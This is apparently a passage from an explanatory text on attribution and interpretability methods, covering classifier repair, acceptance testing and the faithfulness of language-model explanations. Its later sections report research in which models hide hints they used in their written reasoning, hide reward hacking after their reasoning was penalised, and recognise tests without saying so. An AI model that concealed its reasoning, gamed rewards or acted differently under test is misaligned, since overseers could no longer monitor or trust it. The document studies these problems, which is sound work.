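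Finally, a repair can destroy useful features. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, projective ClArC nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between pictures with the planted pattern (17.1%) and without it (16.9%), but the network had classified 94.4% of the clean pictures correctly before the repair. Someone who looked only at the difference would have called the repair a success. Accuracy did not collapse like this for Delzer and Bender, who tuned projective ClArC at length and refitted the later layers, so the method's results depend heavily on how people apply it.

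A correction can also do less obvious damage. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on real skin lesions, the Ross penalty raised worst group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average group accuracy by 9.5. They found that the network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches.

### The acceptance test

The maintainer should decide how to test a repair before making it, and set aside data that play no part in the training or in the choice between candidate repairs. An invented comparison for the ruler classifier shows what the tests have to distinguish. Of the original photographs, 24% are melanomas with a ruler, 1% are melanomas without one, 1% are harmless lesions with a ruler and 74% are harmless lesions without one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

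| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 0 | 84 | 68 |
| Harmless, ruler | 0 | 86 | 70 |
| Harmless, no ruler | 100 | 92 | 72 |
| Average group accuracy | 50 | 88 | 70 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 98.0 | 91.4 | 71.5 |

Repair B leaves the smallest differences between groups, but it removes much of the classifier's ability to recognise lesions. Repair A is much better, although it also lowers ordinary accuracy. Some loss is normal, because relying on the ruler did produce correct answers on this collection. To check whether the loss is larger than necessary, the maintainer can compare the repaired classifier with one trained on photographs that never contained a ruler.

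Accuracy in each group should be measured on fresh photographs from another clinic or a later period, with enough cases in every group. If a classifier gets 85% of 200 photographs right, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. With eight photographs it is 12.6 points, which is too imprecise to tell repair A from repair B. Clinics may have few photographs of melanomas without rulers, but a nurse can photograph new patients' lesions twice, with a ruler and without.

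The maintainer can also use those pairs to repeat the test that established the fault. Adding or removing the ruler should no longer change the classifier's decision. The maintainer should also vary the pen marks, separately and together with the ruler, in case the classifier now relies on them instead. If the repair used edited pictures, the test should use real ones or a different editing method, because the classifier may have learned to respond to traces left by the original editing.

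The maintainer measures ordinary accuracy on the mix of cases the classifier will meet in use, and agrees with the domain expert in advance on how large a loss is acceptable. For a cancer classifier, the maintainer should count missed melanomas separately from false alarms, because a single accuracy figure can hide a dangerous rise in missed melanomas if false alarms fall.

The maintainer should run the same tests after each retraining. New data can bring back the ruler's correlation or introduce another one, and two training runs on the same data can produce models that rely on different features. A repair to one version's weights is also lost if the next version is trained from scratch on the old photographs. Keeping the tests fixed makes the results comparable, but the maintainer should also add fresh cases from time to time. Otherwise, choosing the best of many versions on the same few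 hundred photographs eventually favors versions that scored well by luck, as happened with two validation pictures per group.

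## Comparing language models with people

A classifier produces one score for each input, so it is clear what an attribution explains. This is less clear for a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. The model can also give reasons for its answer in writing. These look much more like what a doctor or lawyer would say than a heatmap does, so readers can easily compare them with human reasons but may also accept them without checking.

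### Which output to explain

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". If every word the model has processed so far can receive attribution for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. Most of it goes to "black" if only the prompt can receive attribution. Both results are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

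Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a language model should come with a "contract" that specifies five things:

- the score it explains, such as a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output it explains, which may be one token or a longer passage
- how the model generates text
- which features can receive attribution

Leaving these unstated can lead a maintainer to the wrong repair. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a claim that isn't there. An attribution for the false word gives most of the credit to the words the model had just written, and the maintainer concludes that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The attribution shows what helped predict the next word. To find out whether a passage in the document misled the model, the maintainer has to hold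 the partial summary fixed and attribute the false word to the document alone.

Nguyen measured the size of the problem on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the general instructions 10%. The other 36% went to formatting markers that carry no content. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed considerably. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. These answers were at most 16 tokens long. If a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers, its own words may well receive a larger share.

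Holding the model's written reasoning fixed also has a drawback. If the model has already written "so the lesion is probably a melanoma", the final answer "melanoma" follows from that sentence, and the patient's record may get almost no attribution even though it influenced the sentence. Measuring the record's whole influence requires changing it and letting the model write its reasoning and answer again.

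The choice of score matters as much for language models as it did for classifiers. Attributions for a token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability ranked the prompt's tokens differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Nguyen also mentions that Yin and Neubig got attributions that were easier to interpret by explaining why a model wrote one word rather than another. Explanations of this kind suit comparisons with experts, because a dermatologist usually explains why a lesion is a melanoma rather than a harmless mole.

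With language models, using more steps doesn't always make the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the change in the output. For OLMoE, the median discrepancy between their sum and that change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can switch abruptly between the baseline and the real input. When Nguyen kept the selection fixed, the median discrepancy fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

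The attributions were useful despite the discrepancy. For 91% of the words tested, deleting tokens in order of attribution lowered the score faster than deleting them in random order. The size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to how well an attribution did on this test, so a deletion test is a better way to judge whether an attribution is useful.

### Tracing an answer to passages

Individual tokens are often too small a unit for an expert to judge. A doctor checking a summary of a patient's records wants to know which letter or test result a claim came from. *ContextCite* (2024) attributes a model's response to passages of the text it was given. It works much like LIME, but switches off whole passages, such as sentences. Its linear rule predicts how probable the original response is given the remaining passages, so the model doesn't need to write a new one.

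The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a summary contains the phrase "melanoma in 2019", and for simplicity each word is one token, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The phrase then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Several letters mention the melanoma, but only the pathology report gives the year. Without the report, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and the phrase's probability would fall to 0.0072. Only the year's probability changed, so it makes sense to attribute each claim separately. *ContextCite* can attribute either individual claims or a complete response.

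Removing passages in random combinations also helps when two letters both give the year, since removing either one alone would change little.

A high score means that a passage made the model more likely to produce the claim, not that the passage supports it. If the model took 2019 from the date on an unrelated letter, that letter would get a high score. A doctor could compare the highest-scoring passage with the one they would cite for the same claim, and a mismatch would be a good reason to check the claim.

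### Words people mark and words models name

Another way to learn which words mattered is to ask the model. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared the words that models named when asked with the words that attribution methods picked out. They used three tasks for which people had already marked the important words:

- e-SNLI: natural language inference on pairs of sentences.
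- FEVER: decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim.
- MedicalBios: identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

The F1 score measures agreement between the words people marked and the words the model named. For two sets of words, it equals the Dice coefficient. In one example, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second says there are ten. People marked "five" and "ten", while GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten". One word in each pair matches, so F1 is 0.5.

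To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked the selected words and counted how often the model's answer changed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, after further training on each task. The attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient, and all figures are percentages:

| | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with people (F1)** | | | |
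| Words the model named | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 |
| Words from attribution | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| **Answers changed by masking** | | | |
| Words the model named | 22.3 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Words from attribution | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Words people marked | 51.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 28.3 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

On the biographies, the words the model named agreed with people much better than the attributions did, but masking the named words changed slightly fewer answers than masking the words picked by attribution. The difference is only about three biographies, so it is safer to conclude that much better agreement brought no gain in faithfulness. On e-SNLI, masking the words the model named changed fewer answers than masking random words. This may be partly because the model sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left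 less to mask.

For all three open models and all three tasks, the words chosen by the best attribution method changed more answers than the words the model named. The words people had marked usually did better still, as human attention did in Shen's tests of GLIMPSE. People's marks can therefore show what a model's answer depends on better than the model's own explanation does.

The masking test only works if masking words can change the model's answer, a requirement that earlier studies had missed. Before the extra training, some of the models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Llama-2 answered that the second sentence follows from the first in over 80% of the e-SNLI examples, and even masking every word never changed its answer, so no choice of words could have looked faithful.

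Training also affected the two kinds of explanation differently. On e-SNLI, Llama-3's agreement with people rose from 44.6 to 49.2 for attributions but fell from 43.1 to 30.0 for the words the model named. Getting better at a task evidently does not make a model better at describing how it does the task.

These models are far weaker than those of 2026, and stronger models named words that matched people's more closely. GPT-4 Turbo scored 52.5, 43.2 and 60.8 on the three tasks without extra training. The researchers could not compute attributions for it because its weights are not public, and they did not report a masking test. Its higher scores therefore don't show whether its explanations are faithful.

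### Testing stated reasons

Most people who ask a language model for its reasons get sentences rather than a list of words. A maintainer and an expert can test these sentences by changing facts in the prompt:

1. List the facts that might affect the answer, and ask the expert how much each one should matter.
2. Run the original prompt many times and record the answers and the stated reasons, since both can vary from run to run.
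3. Change one fact, leave everything else alone, and run the new prompt just as often.
4. Calculate how far the answers moved.
5. Count how often the stated reasons, for both versions, give that fact as a reason.
6. Do the same for the other facts.

Suppose a model reads letters from family doctors and decides whether a patient with a suspicious mole needs an urgent appointment. For one letter, it answers "urgent" in 90% of the runs. These invented results show what the test can reveal:

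| Fact changed | Dermatologist's view | Fall in "urgent" answers | Stated reasons that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mole has darkened | Should matter | 30 points | 90% |
| The border is irregular | Should matter | 20 points | 80% |
| The patient is 62 | Should matter a little | 5 points | 50% |
| The patient has private insurance | Should not matter | 25 points | 0% |

The stated reasons would satisfy a dermatologist because they cite only medical facts. But the last row shows a fault that a reader could not find by reading the reasons or comparing them with the dermatologist's. The row for age shows a milder error, since half of the stated reasons cite age even though it hardly affects the answer.

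The correlation between the last two columns measures how faithful the stated reasons are. Here it is only 0.11, but it would be 0.99 without the row for insurance. A test can find a hidden influence only if somebody thinks of changing the right fact, so the list should include facts that ought to be irrelevant. The number of runs also limits which effects a test can detect. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of a fall from 90% to 65% is 5.6 percentage points. The effect of insurance would therefore be clear, but a fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

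*Walk the Talk?* (2025) developed a formal version of this test. For each concept in a question, it estimates how much changing the concept affects the answer, and how often the model's explanations for the original and changed questions imply that the concept had an effect. A model is faithful on a question if the two sets of numbers agree, and its score for a dataset is the average over the questions. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of people's social identity. On medical questions, some made misleading claims about which clinical evidence had affected the answer.

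Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models hints about the answers to questions and tested whether the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the prompt presented the hint as information obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. In most of these cases, a reader relying on the written reasoning would not have known that the model used the hint.

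In another of these experiments, the researchers rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a justification for the wrong answer. Anyone comparing this reasoning with an expert's might conclude that the model had misunderstood the subject and try to correct that, even though the error came from following the hint.

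### Carrying the one

Changing facts shows which ones a model uses, but not how it combines them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, traces the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined that the last digit must be 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

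When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic by producing correct answers.

The test with changed facts would not have exposed this, because both methods use all four digits, and changing any of them changes the answer either way. The two methods should fail differently, but their errors would not always be distinguishable. If the estimate were too far off, the answer would be wrong by ten but still have the right last digit, and forgetting to carry the one produces the same kind of error. The researchers could tell the methods apart because they had traced the model's internal activity.

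A model's false account of how it worked out a sum does little harm, since anyone can check the answer. A false account matters more when an expert relies on it to predict where the model will fail.

### Training a model to give better reasons

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model's written reasoning when it reveals a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that did this by accident. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, but it also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

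Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose by 26% too, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

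In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Attribution penalties in classifiers carry a similar danger, because they can produce a clean heatmap while the classifier still depends on the penalised feature.

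Some models can also change what they write in their reasoning when prompted to. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. The more control a model has over its written reasoning, the less the maintainer can infer from an omission in it.

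Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, rewarded agreement with people instead. They trained models that answer questions about pictures, using 8,080 examples in which a box marked the part of the picture needed for the answer. For each response, their software draws a saliency map by adding up what each part of the picture contributes directly to the words of the answer, by way of the written reasoning. The reward is

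(saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole picture)

plus one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. If 30% of the saliency falls inside the box, a correct answer in the right format earns 2.3 points.

After training with the new reward, the most salient point fell inside the box for 38.6% of the test pictures, compared with 24.5% for the original model. A model trained without the new reward reached 32.6%, so the reward does not explain the whole gain. The share of saliency inside the box also rose, from 19.3% for the original model to 25.3% without the new reward and 30.1% with it.

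These figures show that the training raised the quantity it rewarded, but not that the model depends more on the marked region, since the same kind of map served as both the reward and the test. The map leaves out indirect and negative contributions, so a model could still use the background in ways the map doesn't show. Gong and colleagues argue that indirect contributions are small, and their maps matched or beat rival methods in deletion tests. They ran those tests on a smaller model before this training, so the results support the mapping method but not the claim that the trained model's reasoning became more faithful.

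The accuracy results are more encouraging. The full method beat training without the saliency reward by an average of 1.5 percentage points on nine benchmarks. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method. The reward therefore probably changed more than the maps. A direct test would be to erase the marked region from new pictures and see whether the trained model's answers change more than the original model's, then repeat this with the background.

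This reward can also discourage the model from using better evidence outside the boxes. If an annotator had drawn a box around the player in Shen's tennis picture, for example, the reward would have discouraged the model from using the colour of the court.

### Translating internal activity into text

Because written reasoning can leave things out, some researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. A language model represents what it is processing in long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that earlier tools for studying activations produced results that still needed interpretation. Its method translates activations into ordinary sentences, which a domain expert could read.

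*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

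This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The first copy could write a plausible but partly wrong sentence, as long as the second can still rebuild most of the numbers from it. However, the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and that they revealed, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

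Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, so human reviewers could not have found them by reading its answers. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the descriptions indicated such cases on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its benchmark score may not predict its behaviour in use.

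A description shows at most what information an activation contains, not what the answer depends on. If a description of the model that reads referral letters mentioned private insurance, this would show that the activation contained that information, but the information might not affect the decision. The maintainer would still have to edit the letter and see whether the answer changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings in similar ways, by varying the prompt and comparing the descriptions with the results of other methods.

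Simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, reveal less. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, some of which never appear in its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate calculation to each group and discarding the groups that gave poor results. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they describe the work as preliminary.

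Any such tool also needs testing on the kind of text the model will process in use. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used chat conversations to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools that translate a model's activations into text. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The team says these tools are proving practical, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve.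 Anthropic already uses such tools in some of the monitors it runs on released models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
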